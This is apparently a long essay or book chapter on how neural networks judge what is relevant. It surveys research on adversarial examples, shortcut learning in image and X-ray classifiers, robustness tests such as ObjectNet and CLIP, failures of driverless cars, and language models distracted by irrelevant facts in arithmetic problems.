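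When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformer performed optimally on those rules but could not solve problems with new ones. Its predictions were close to those of an ideal statistician who assumes that no other rules exist. Such a statistician would take examples of a new rule as evidence for some mixture of the old ones, a precise case of assimilation.

When trained on far more rules, the transformer's predictions departed from this ideal, and it could solve problems with new rules. A smaller transformer changed in this way at about 2,900 rules, and beyond that it learned much as it would have from an unlimited variety. A transformer can therefore treat every new task as a version of an old one, as the critics say, but in these tests whether it did so depended on the variety of its training rather than on its design.

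The new problems were still of the same general kind as the old ones. The title of *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) suggests a similar limit. Model selection means choosing the kind of pattern that fits the data. A transformer might choose well among the kinds of pattern in its training data but be unable to handle another kind.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives stronger support to the critics. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and found that their reasoning was brittle when the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question differed from training. They conclude that the written steps approximate those in the training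 data, and that their success depends on how closely a new question matches that data.

A model that fails when a problem's format changes, but nothing that matters to the answer does, has not separated the problem from its presentation. But a model trained only in an artificial environment may have had too little variety in its training to learn this distinction. The experiment with hidden rules suggests that more variety could make a large difference, so the failures with format do not show that large language models must have the same weakness.

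*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a transformer can learn to ignore what is irrelevant. In the experiment, a transformer learned to follow chains of assignments from one variable to another, up to four steps long. Each program also contained chains that were irrelevant to the question.

The transformer at first gave random numbers, then favoured assignments near the beginning of the program, whether or not they were connected to the question, and only later developed its general mechanism. Someone who tested it only in the second phase might have concluded that transformers rely on superficial patterns, so a network's failure at one stage of training is weak evidence about what its design can learn.

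But this relevance problem is much easier than the one Dennett's robots faced. The program contains everything that matters to the answer, and a single rule identifies the relevant assignments: start with the variable in the question and follow the chain. A transformer can learn this rule because it is the same in every program. Nobody has found a comparable rule for deciding what matters in a kitchen or a conversation, and it is unclear whether more varied training would lead a network to one.

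## What adversarial examples show

In the experiments with invented programs, researchers knew which lines mattered to the answer. Nobody can list everything in a photograph that bears on what it shows, but researchers can change the photograph and see whether a network changes its label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found changes that people could hardly see but that made networks give wrong labels. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled a random selection of photographs as ostriches after such changes.

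The changes came from a search for whatever would mislead the network, and random changes mislead it much less. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in so much random noise that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, although people could read them easily.

### How many tiny changes add up

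Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that most of the effect comes from many small changes adding up. Suppose a model tells pandas from gibbons by multiplying each of 150,000 brightness values by a weight and adding the results. A positive total means panda and a negative one means gibbon. The brightness values run from 0 to 1, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. Now suppose every brightness value changes by 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00004 on average, but together they lower it by 6. A total of 3, which gives "panda" a probability of about 95 per cent, becomes −3, which gives "gibbon" the same probability.

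In general, if there are *n* input values, the weights have an average size of *m*, and each value changes by *ε*, the total can move by

ε × m × n

The shift in the total grows with the number of values, even though each change stays tiny. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and in this example they would typically move the total by about 0.02.

Designers often build neural networks from units that behave much like sums, because this makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues altered handwritten digits as though the network were a single sum, using larger changes that still left the digits readable. The network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

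However, this explanation assumes that no unit switches on or off between the original image and the altered one, because a switch would change the sum, as in Hein's proof. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that units did switch, more often in the harmful direction than in a random one. Many small effects may still add up across these switches, but one simple sum doesn't describe what the network does.

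Even a complete account of the arithmetic would not explain why the weights respond to these tiny differences. The response might reflect accidents of training or something real about pandas and gibbons.

### Confident labels for meaningless images

Networks can also give familiar labels to images that show nothing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a program that repeatedly varied images and kept those that a network labelled most confidently. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, but for a network trained on handwritten digits, the program produced meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

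They suspected that the network had been fooled because its training set of digits was small, so they tried one trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. This network was harder to fool with images resembling television static. Its median confidence in them was about 22 per cent, although in 45 categories it still classified some with at least 99 per cent confidence. Images made of regular patterns fooled it much more easily, with a median confidence of 88 per cent, similar to that for real photographs.

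It is hard to imagine a plainer case of assimilation, since the network could have spread its probability over all 1,000 categories instead.

The patterned images often contained features typical of their label. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one category from the others. Red stitching distinguishes a baseball from nearly everything else in the training photographs, and the network never had to learn that stitching without a ball is not a baseball. Some images repeated one element many times, and removing a few copies often made the network slightly less confident. A network that recognized the overall structure of objects should have become more confident, since real objects seldom have dozens of copies of the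 same part.

So the features the network used were relevant to its training task of choosing among 1,000 kinds of object, but much less useful for deciding whether there was an object at all.

One remedy is to add a category for fooling images and retrain the network. For the network trained on photographs, this reduced its median confidence in newly made fooling images from 88 to 12 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures into the new category, because people had made them with the same kind of drawing program as the fooling images. It had learned to detect a style of image rather than whether an image shows anything. For the digit network, 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

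Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model, which also learns how likely an image is to occur, might be harder to fool because it could discount its answers for improbable images. But one generative model that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 97.5 per cent of adversarial digits, so learning how likely images are does not by itself prevent mistakes on altered ones.

### Do networks overfit noise?

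An early explanation for adversarial examples was overfitting. If that were right, an image altered to fool one network should seldom fool another trained on different examples, because each network would have fitted chance patterns in its own training data.

Szegedy and colleagues divided a collection of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Many images altered to fool a network trained on one half also fooled networks trained on the other. In another test, which used networks trained on the same data, a second network misclassified 20.3 per cent of the images altered to fool the first. Random noise caused no errors in the second network, even though it changed the images more.

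Different networks also tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a much simpler one with no hidden layers. When both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. A group of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of images altered to fool the group, even though averaging their outputs should cancel errors specific to each network.

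This is strong evidence against the idea that each network has its own random flaws, but weaker evidence that the networks have learned something about the world, because two halves of one image collection can share peculiarities that other images lack.

### Training a network on the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the alterations contain information about real categories. Their experiment had five steps:

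1. They trained a network in the usual way on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, they chose a new label at random. A photograph of a dog might get the label "cat".
3. They altered the photograph slightly so that the trained network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels. To a person, nearly all of these labels would seem wrong.
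5. They tested the new network on normal photographs, with the correct labels, that neither network had been trained on.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. If the alterations were meaningless noise, it should have learned almost nothing about real cats and dogs.

In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". This made the test harder, because a network that relied on shape would learn to call normal dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of normal photographs correctly. Results were better on a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

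| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that really do help to predict the category. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. In the simplest case there are two categories, and the label *y* is +1 for one and −1 for the other. With E standing for the average over all images, a feature is useful if

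E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it tends to be positive for the first category and negative for the second. It is robust if it remains useful after the most harmful small change *δ* to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this second condition. The shape of a dog's ears should survive a tiny change in brightness, but a faint texture might not. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two, because it rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.

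The team also did the reverse experiment. They made images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist alterations, then gave a new network ordinary training on those images. The new network classified normal photographs well and was considerably harder to fool. The training method was the same in both cases, so the vulnerability depended partly on which patterns the data contained.

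*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) notes that even researchers who doubted these conclusions replicated the results. One of them, Eric Wallace, objected that the altered images had passed on what the first network learned from correct labels. Buckner reports that the team agreed, but replied that the images could have passed on only non-robust features. The reply seems right. The second network did not discover these features independently, but it could not have used them to classify normal photographs unless normal photographs contained them.

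Some adversarial examples work differently. Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, altered images in ways that fooled one network but not others. A network trained on those images did not learn to classify normal photographs. Such examples may therefore exploit a flaw in a particular network, while others exploit patterns that many networks learn.

### Do people respond to the same patterns?

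Adversarial alterations can sometimes mislead people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They had altered the images to fool ten networks at once. The changes were large enough for people to notice but too small to mislead someone with plenty of time.

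Most participants made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals: 29 of 35 for cats and dogs, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The alterations might have caused mistakes just by making the images less clear, so the researchers also tested images with each alteration turned upside down before it was added. For cats and dogs, 22 of the 35 participants made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down.

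In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make networks answer "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of labels, they chose the targeted label more often than chance would predict. Blurring alone could not explain why they preferred one wrong label to the other.

The effect generally disappeared when people could look for longer. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that connections running back from later to earlier stages of the visual system may protect people. Alternatively, they say, people with unlimited time may also be vulnerable, but to alterations that these networks cannot help researchers find.

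Smaller alterations may also have some effect on people, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. But an influence on perception can be much weaker than a mistake about what an image shows. A network may confidently call an elephant a clock after changes that a person would dismiss as a fault in the picture.

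In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess how a network had labelled meaningless images. They showed 200 people 48 of these fooling images, each with the network's label and a label taken from another of the images. People chose the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When a different group chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among the group's five most popular choices for 63 per cent of the images. The results were similar when people were asked only which label fitted best, without thinking about a machine.

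The network's behaviour looks less strange when we consider that a person who had to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob would probably say "bagel" too. Buckner describes Zhou and Firestone's hypothesis that networks model what things look like to people but were never trained to distinguish how something looks from what people think it is. For example, a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog and still know that it is a cloud.

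But the agreement between people and networks seems to depend heavily on the choices people are given. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the labels offered and the way the images were made, agreement fell almost to chance. Even when several networks gave an image the same label with high confidence, people seldom chose it.

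Together, the studies suggest that people and networks use some of the same cues but weight them very differently. Both may associate the blob's colour with a bagel, but only the network classifies the blob as a bagel with near certainty.

### Training a network to ignore small changes

Developers can train a network on altered images with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. They keep making new alterations as the network changes, so that it cannot just learn to handle the old ones. The aim is to find the weights that minimize

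E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where *L* is the loss for an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and *δ* is any change within a chosen limit. This replaces the average loss on the original images with the average loss after the most harmful allowed change to each.

In an early version of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues, the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Adding random noise during training had almost no effect, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

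Adversarial training often makes networks less accurate on normal photographs, because they can no longer rely on useful but fragile patterns. But robustness doesn't always require a loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which one rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a different rule that is accurate but not robust.

In robust training, the designers make part of the judgment of relevance themselves. They decide that changes below a certain size must not affect the label, and they train the network accordingly. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as building human assumptions into the network. The assumption is sensible for photographs of animals, but in a medical scan a very faint difference might be the only sign of a disease.

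Researchers are still studying the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a general claim in its title about convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition. The claim covers only most of these networks, so training may still be able to produce exceptions.

Another possible cause is that networks represent more features than they can keep separate. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units had as much in common as those that most activated a single unit. This suggests that a network represents features as directions in a space, with each feature spread over many units. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Suppose 100 minor features each overlap with "dog", so that raising one by 1 raises "dog" by 0.1. Raising all of them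 by 0.05 would then raise "dog" by 0.5, even though nothing doglike had appeared in the image.

This is the same addition as before, but inside the network. If overlap is the main cause, a network with more room for its features might be harder to fool even with the same training photographs. Overlap alone doesn't explain why networks trained on wrongly labelled images could classify normal ones, unless different networks arrange their features in similar ways.

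### Are the invisible patterns irrelevant?

A pattern can be relevant even if people cannot see it. Buckner gives the example of birds with four types of colour receptor, which can see real differences in plumage that most people cannot. These differences may explain why a display attracts a mate, and someone who considered only the colours visible to people would miss them.

Non-robust features might be like this, but Buckner also considers that they may be artefacts, patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. An artefact can be useful for prediction and still mislead anyone who doesn't know where it comes from. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch because of the Doppler effect. A listener who didn't understand the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn had changed, but weather forecasters use it to measure speed.

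Buckner connects the choice between these possibilities to "grue". The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people prefer to generalize about green things rather than grue ones because evolution gave them a sense of similarity that served their ancestors well. This gives people some reason to trust the features that stand out to them, but Buckner points out that it does not show that other features are unsuitable for generalizing. Quine expected mature sciences to leave the everyday sense of similarity behind. Whether patterns that a network uses but people cannot see can count as knowledge is therefore an open question about induction, which a high test score does not settle.

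Buckner proposes classifying these features and finding out which network designs produce each kind. Researchers could also check whether the same feature appears with very different learning methods. If it does, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

This would not rule out a shortcut, though, because Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collections as the training data. Every learning method might find a faint pattern left by the cameras. A network that relied on this pattern, like the one that relied on the weather in the tank legend, would pass such a test as easily as one that relied on a pattern in the animals' fur.

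Adversarial examples show that networks and people judge similarity differently. Two photographs that look identical to a person can differ, for a network, in a feature that usually matters. The critics' argument also requires that the network be wrong to treat that feature as relevant. This is clear for the fooling images, since there is no starfish in the picture. The altered photographs are also mislabelled, but the pattern behind the mistake may have been good evidence in every unaltered photograph. Researchers have to test networks on ordinary photographs from other places and sources to find out whether the pattern is good evidence more widely.

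## Image recognition and driverless cars in unfamiliar scenes

Biologists study wild animals with camera traps, which take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures all have much the same background. This makes camera traps a good way to test whether the patterns a network learns in some places are good evidence elsewhere. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested this with 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest.

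The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from the same sites on other days and from nine new sites. Its error rate was 19 per cent at the familiar sites and 41 per cent at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 per cent. Cropping removes most of the background, but it also makes a small animal fill more of the picture, so it is hard to tell which change helped more. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites, where the lighting and the camera angle could also differ.

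Beery and colleagues also tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

### How networks learn shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many seemingly unrelated failures happen because networks learn shortcuts. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can label them correctly by detecting grass. As in the tank story, testing the network on new photographs from the same source does not reveal the shortcut.

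They demonstrated this by training a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use their location. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location or pixel count.

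A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same weights everywhere in the image, but it can learn others. For example, Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

Animals also take shortcuts, so a tendency to use whatever predicts the answer does not distinguish networks from other learners. Rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. People recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's answers much less than it affects those of networks.

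Grass is evidence of a cow, and a person would also use it to identify a distant brown blob. The network's mistake is to give the grass so much weight even when the cow is in plain view. To avoid this, the network would have to adjust the weight it gives one clue based on the others.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

Medical images contain shortcuts that few people would think of. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on X-rays from Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking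 gives 1.

The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1 per cent of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by institution alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily do this. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which institution an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for both.

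Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figure of 0.815 is imprecise. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers made training sets of equal size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the two institutions it was trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one of them, the network did better on new X-rays from those two institutions, but not on those from Indiana.

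The hospital is good evidence of whether a patient picked from the combined collection has pneumonia. But it cannot help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which of her patients has pneumonia, because they are all at Mount Sinai. Whether the hospital is relevant depends on what the doctor wants to know, and the network got no information about that in training.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports a more extreme case. Many researchers had trained networks on X-rays of Covid patients from one source and X-rays of patients without Covid from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on similar data and obtained AUCs of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere. The scores of simpler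 networks fell as much, so the size of the network was not the problem.

They then altered the X-rays to find out what the networks relied on. An X-ray carries a marker showing which side is left or right, and the style of marker differed between the sources. In one Covid patient's X-ray, they replaced the marker with one from a patient without Covid. The network's odds that the patient had Covid fell by a factor of about 280, but the original odds were so high that the new ones still amounted to a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

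The networks could also learn something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make ordinary X-rays look like those of Covid patients. It changed the markers but also made the lungs cloudier, a sign that radiologists look for.

Even testing a network at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. If more men than women had the disease everywhere, for example, a network could do fairly well by detecting the patient's sex.

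Engineers can often remove a shortcut once they know about it. The direction from which technicians take a chest X-ray can be a shortcut, and *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore it. The network did better at outside hospitals than one with standard training. Better data also helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast distinguished Covid patients from others in one public collection, but that three collections curated by medical professionals lacked this flaw. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data does not necessarily help, because it may contain the same shortcuts. All these remedies rely on people to work out what is irrelevant.

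Conditions can also change within one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a Covid network on a second set of patients from the same institution, including some who came almost a year after the last patient in the first set. The network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Familiar objects in unusual positions

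Collections of everyday photographs have biases because people choose what to photograph and how. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove some of these biases. They paid people to photograph objects in their homes and told them which room to use, how to turn each object and where to hold the phone. For example, a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The collection contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, with the objects mostly unobstructed and near the centre.

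Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, using only the 113 kinds of object found in both collections. They report that performance dropped by 40 to 45 per cent. One network, ResNet-152, was right only 29 per cent of the time, whereas people scored about 95 per cent in a preliminary test. The room, the rotation and the viewpoint each changed performance by 15 to 20 per cent between the easiest and hardest conditions. When they counted only the easier conditions, performance mostly returned to its usual level.

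Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs did not solve the problem. Its accuracy rose to 45 per cent with 16 photographs of each kind of object, and to only 50 per cent with 64. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that ObjectNet is also biased, since it contains only indoor objects that people can move.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed computer models of 30 objects, such as a school bus, against a plain background and varied only each object's angle and position. A network trained on ImageNet recognized 83 per cent of the images when the objects appeared in common views. When the angles and positions were random, its median success rate was about 3 per cent. Turning an object by as little as 8 degrees could cause a mistake.

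Some of the random views might also be difficult for people. The network was right more often when the objects were near the camera, so some of the errors probably occurred because distant objects looked small. But the network also failed on images that people could recognize, including real photographs of vehicles in unusual positions. Its typical confidence was 21 per cent when it was wrong and 41 per cent when it was right.

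Alcorn and colleagues then added misclassified views of the 30 objects to the training data, but this did not help much with other objects of the same kinds. The network could learn to recognize one bus upside down without learning that any bus is still a bus when it is upside down.

### Did training on the web solve the problem?

These networks learned mostly from ImageNet, which has a little over a million photographs. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match a vast collection of images from the web with their captions. It did far better than earlier networks on tests that show ImageNet's categories in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches.

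It was not obvious what caused CLIP's improvement. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that CLIP differed from typical networks in its training data, its loss and its use of captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests these explanations separately. Neither the captions, nor the loss, nor the size of the training set accounts for most of the improvement, but training similar networks on a different collection of images makes a substantial difference. The paper concludes that CLIP's success comes mainly from the choice of images it was trained on.

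The varied images might have taught CLIP more general features, or they might have included images so similar to the test images that these were no longer unfamiliar. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) examines the second possibility. The researchers removed web images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's images were, and trained new models on the rest. The new models did not perform significantly worse, so close matches cannot explain most of CLIP's success.

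But removing the closest matches to a test sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training data, so the model does not have to work out for itself how a drawing relates to a photograph. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore sorts web images by style, separating natural images from "renditions", which have simplified or flat textures, as many drawings do. Almost all the test sets that researchers had assumed to contain a single style also contained some images in another. A stricter experiment would train a model only on natural images and test it only on renditions.

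The two papers use different standards of similarity, so their findings do not conflict. CLIP clearly does more than match new images to near-copies, but removing individual images from its training data does not show whether it can handle a style that the data lacks.

*LAION-C* (2025) comes closer to answering the question. Older tests used distortions such as blur, which are common on the web, so this test uses distortions meant to be unfamiliar to models trained on web images. It is harder than the older tests, but the best models match or outperform people on it. This is good evidence that networks can recognize objects even when they look quite different from how they did in training. However, the objects still belong to familiar categories, and better scores do not mean that models recognize objects the way people do.

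Researchers still use camera traps to study how changes of place and time affect image recognition. *WildIng* (2026) tests recognition on pictures from the African savanna as well as Beery's pictures from the American Southwest, a larger change of place than moving a camera within one region. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examines how well recognition holds up over time.

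### Three failures of driverless cars

A driverless car combines learned networks with rules that engineers write. A network might label an object a bicycle, while a rule sets how hard the car brakes. A crash in an unusual scene is therefore evidence about networks only if a network contributed to it.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*. The system first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times. *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking of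 her movement, so the system failed to detect that she was moving into the car's path.

The engineers' design had ruled out the correct label, pedestrian, so the changing labels do not necessarily mean that the classifier lacked a suitable category. NBC Boston quotes an NTSB document saying that the system could not label anything a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not. The Standard's *Software behind self-driving Uber crash didn't recognize jaywalkers* reports that when the system determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed hard braking to avoid erratic driving.

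A car can avoid hitting something without classifying it as a person or a bicycle. The light-seeking robot that Wheeler describes represents obstacles only as regions to avoid. Better rules for tracking and braking might therefore have saved Herzberg even if the system had kept changing its label for her. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim to the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The safety driver, who could have intervened, was watching a video.

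A different failure occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her forward about 20 feet, as Cruise acknowledged.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes and found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the woman before hitting her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. According to Carrier Management (2024), it could have made an emergency stop where it was, but it had failed to locate her after she fell mostly outside the view of its laser sensor. One of its cameras still showed her legs. Fox Business' *Analysis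 reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. The car also failed to recognize that it was already in the lane beside the curb.

Cruise commissioned these findings. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that produced the main report had both Cruise and GM as clients, and Koopman (2024) notes that the published version of the technical analysis is redacted.

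The car treated an unusual collision as a minor side collision and began to pull over. That response is usually sensible after a minor side collision. If a network classified the collision, this is a clear case of the assimilation that critics describe. If the car relied on rules written by engineers, the case shows that rules can fail in the same way. Either way, the car moved forward even though it had tracked a pedestrian directly in its path moments earlier. A global workspace might help to prevent this kind of failure.

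On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) states that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sometimes request confirmation before going ahead, and so many did so that a backlog formed and some waited in the road. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS observes that some also blocked one another.

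By Waymo's account, the cars had a suitable rule for dark signals, and the trouble came from the number of requests for help. Asking for help is a good response to an unfamiliar situation, and a classifier with only three animal categories has no way to do it. But it works only if someone is free to answer. Each car would have benefited from information that the power was out across a whole region, because a dark signal is much less surprising then. Waymo's engineers identified this context as relevant, and in January 2026 Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was updating its fleet to provide it.

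### How these failures bear on safety

Driverless cars could handle strange situations worse than people do and still be safer overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have nine serious crashes from ordinary causes, such as tiredness and drink, and one in a strange situation. Over the same distance, driverless cars might have two ordinary crashes and three in strange situations. That is three times as many crashes in strange situations but half as many altogether. A good overall record therefore doesn't establish that a car can judge what is relevant in a new scene, and it can be safe overall despite a few shocking failures.

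Crash records also leave out some failures. A car that stops in the street during a power cut may hit nothing and still block a fire engine. Cars in a fleet share software, so a situation that one can't handle may cause hundreds to fail at once. A low crash rate on ordinary days is weaker evidence of how the fleet would perform during an event like a power cut.

Failures per unusual situation would be more informative about the relevance problem than crashes per mile. Waymo's 7,000 crossings could start such a count if the count also included the signals where cars stopped or requested help.

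## Language models facing irrelevant details and altered familiar problems

School arithmetic problems are a convenient test of whether a language model can judge relevance, because they are only a few sentences long and their writer knows which facts affect the answer. With a driverless car, by contrast, engineers often learn only afterwards which details of a street mattered. Researchers can add a fact that makes no difference to the answer and see whether the model uses it. They can also change a well-known problem so that the usual solution no longer works, and see whether the model still gives that solution.

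### Adding a fact that makes no difference

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school maths questions. They chose fairly easy ones and wrote many versions of each, with one irrelevant sentence added. For example, one problem states that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age now. The new sentence states that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The answer is 24 with or without it. (The sentence also makes the father only 14 years older than his daughter, but nobody asked about that.)

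The main model in the test was OpenAI's Codex. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 95 per cent of the original problems but only 72.4 per cent of the versions with an irrelevant sentence. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This figure sounds worse than it is, because each problem had about 40 versions. Even a model that solved 95 per cent of the versions, with its mistakes scattered at random, would solve all 40 versions of only about 13 problems in 100.

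Many wrong answers used the number in the irrelevant sentence, but some left out a relevant fact instead. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend in a year. The correct answer is $48. When a sentence was added about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. It did not use the ten months, but it no longer accounted for each bar lasting two months. The new sentence may have drawn attention weight away from the others, although the experiment did not examine the model's internal activity.

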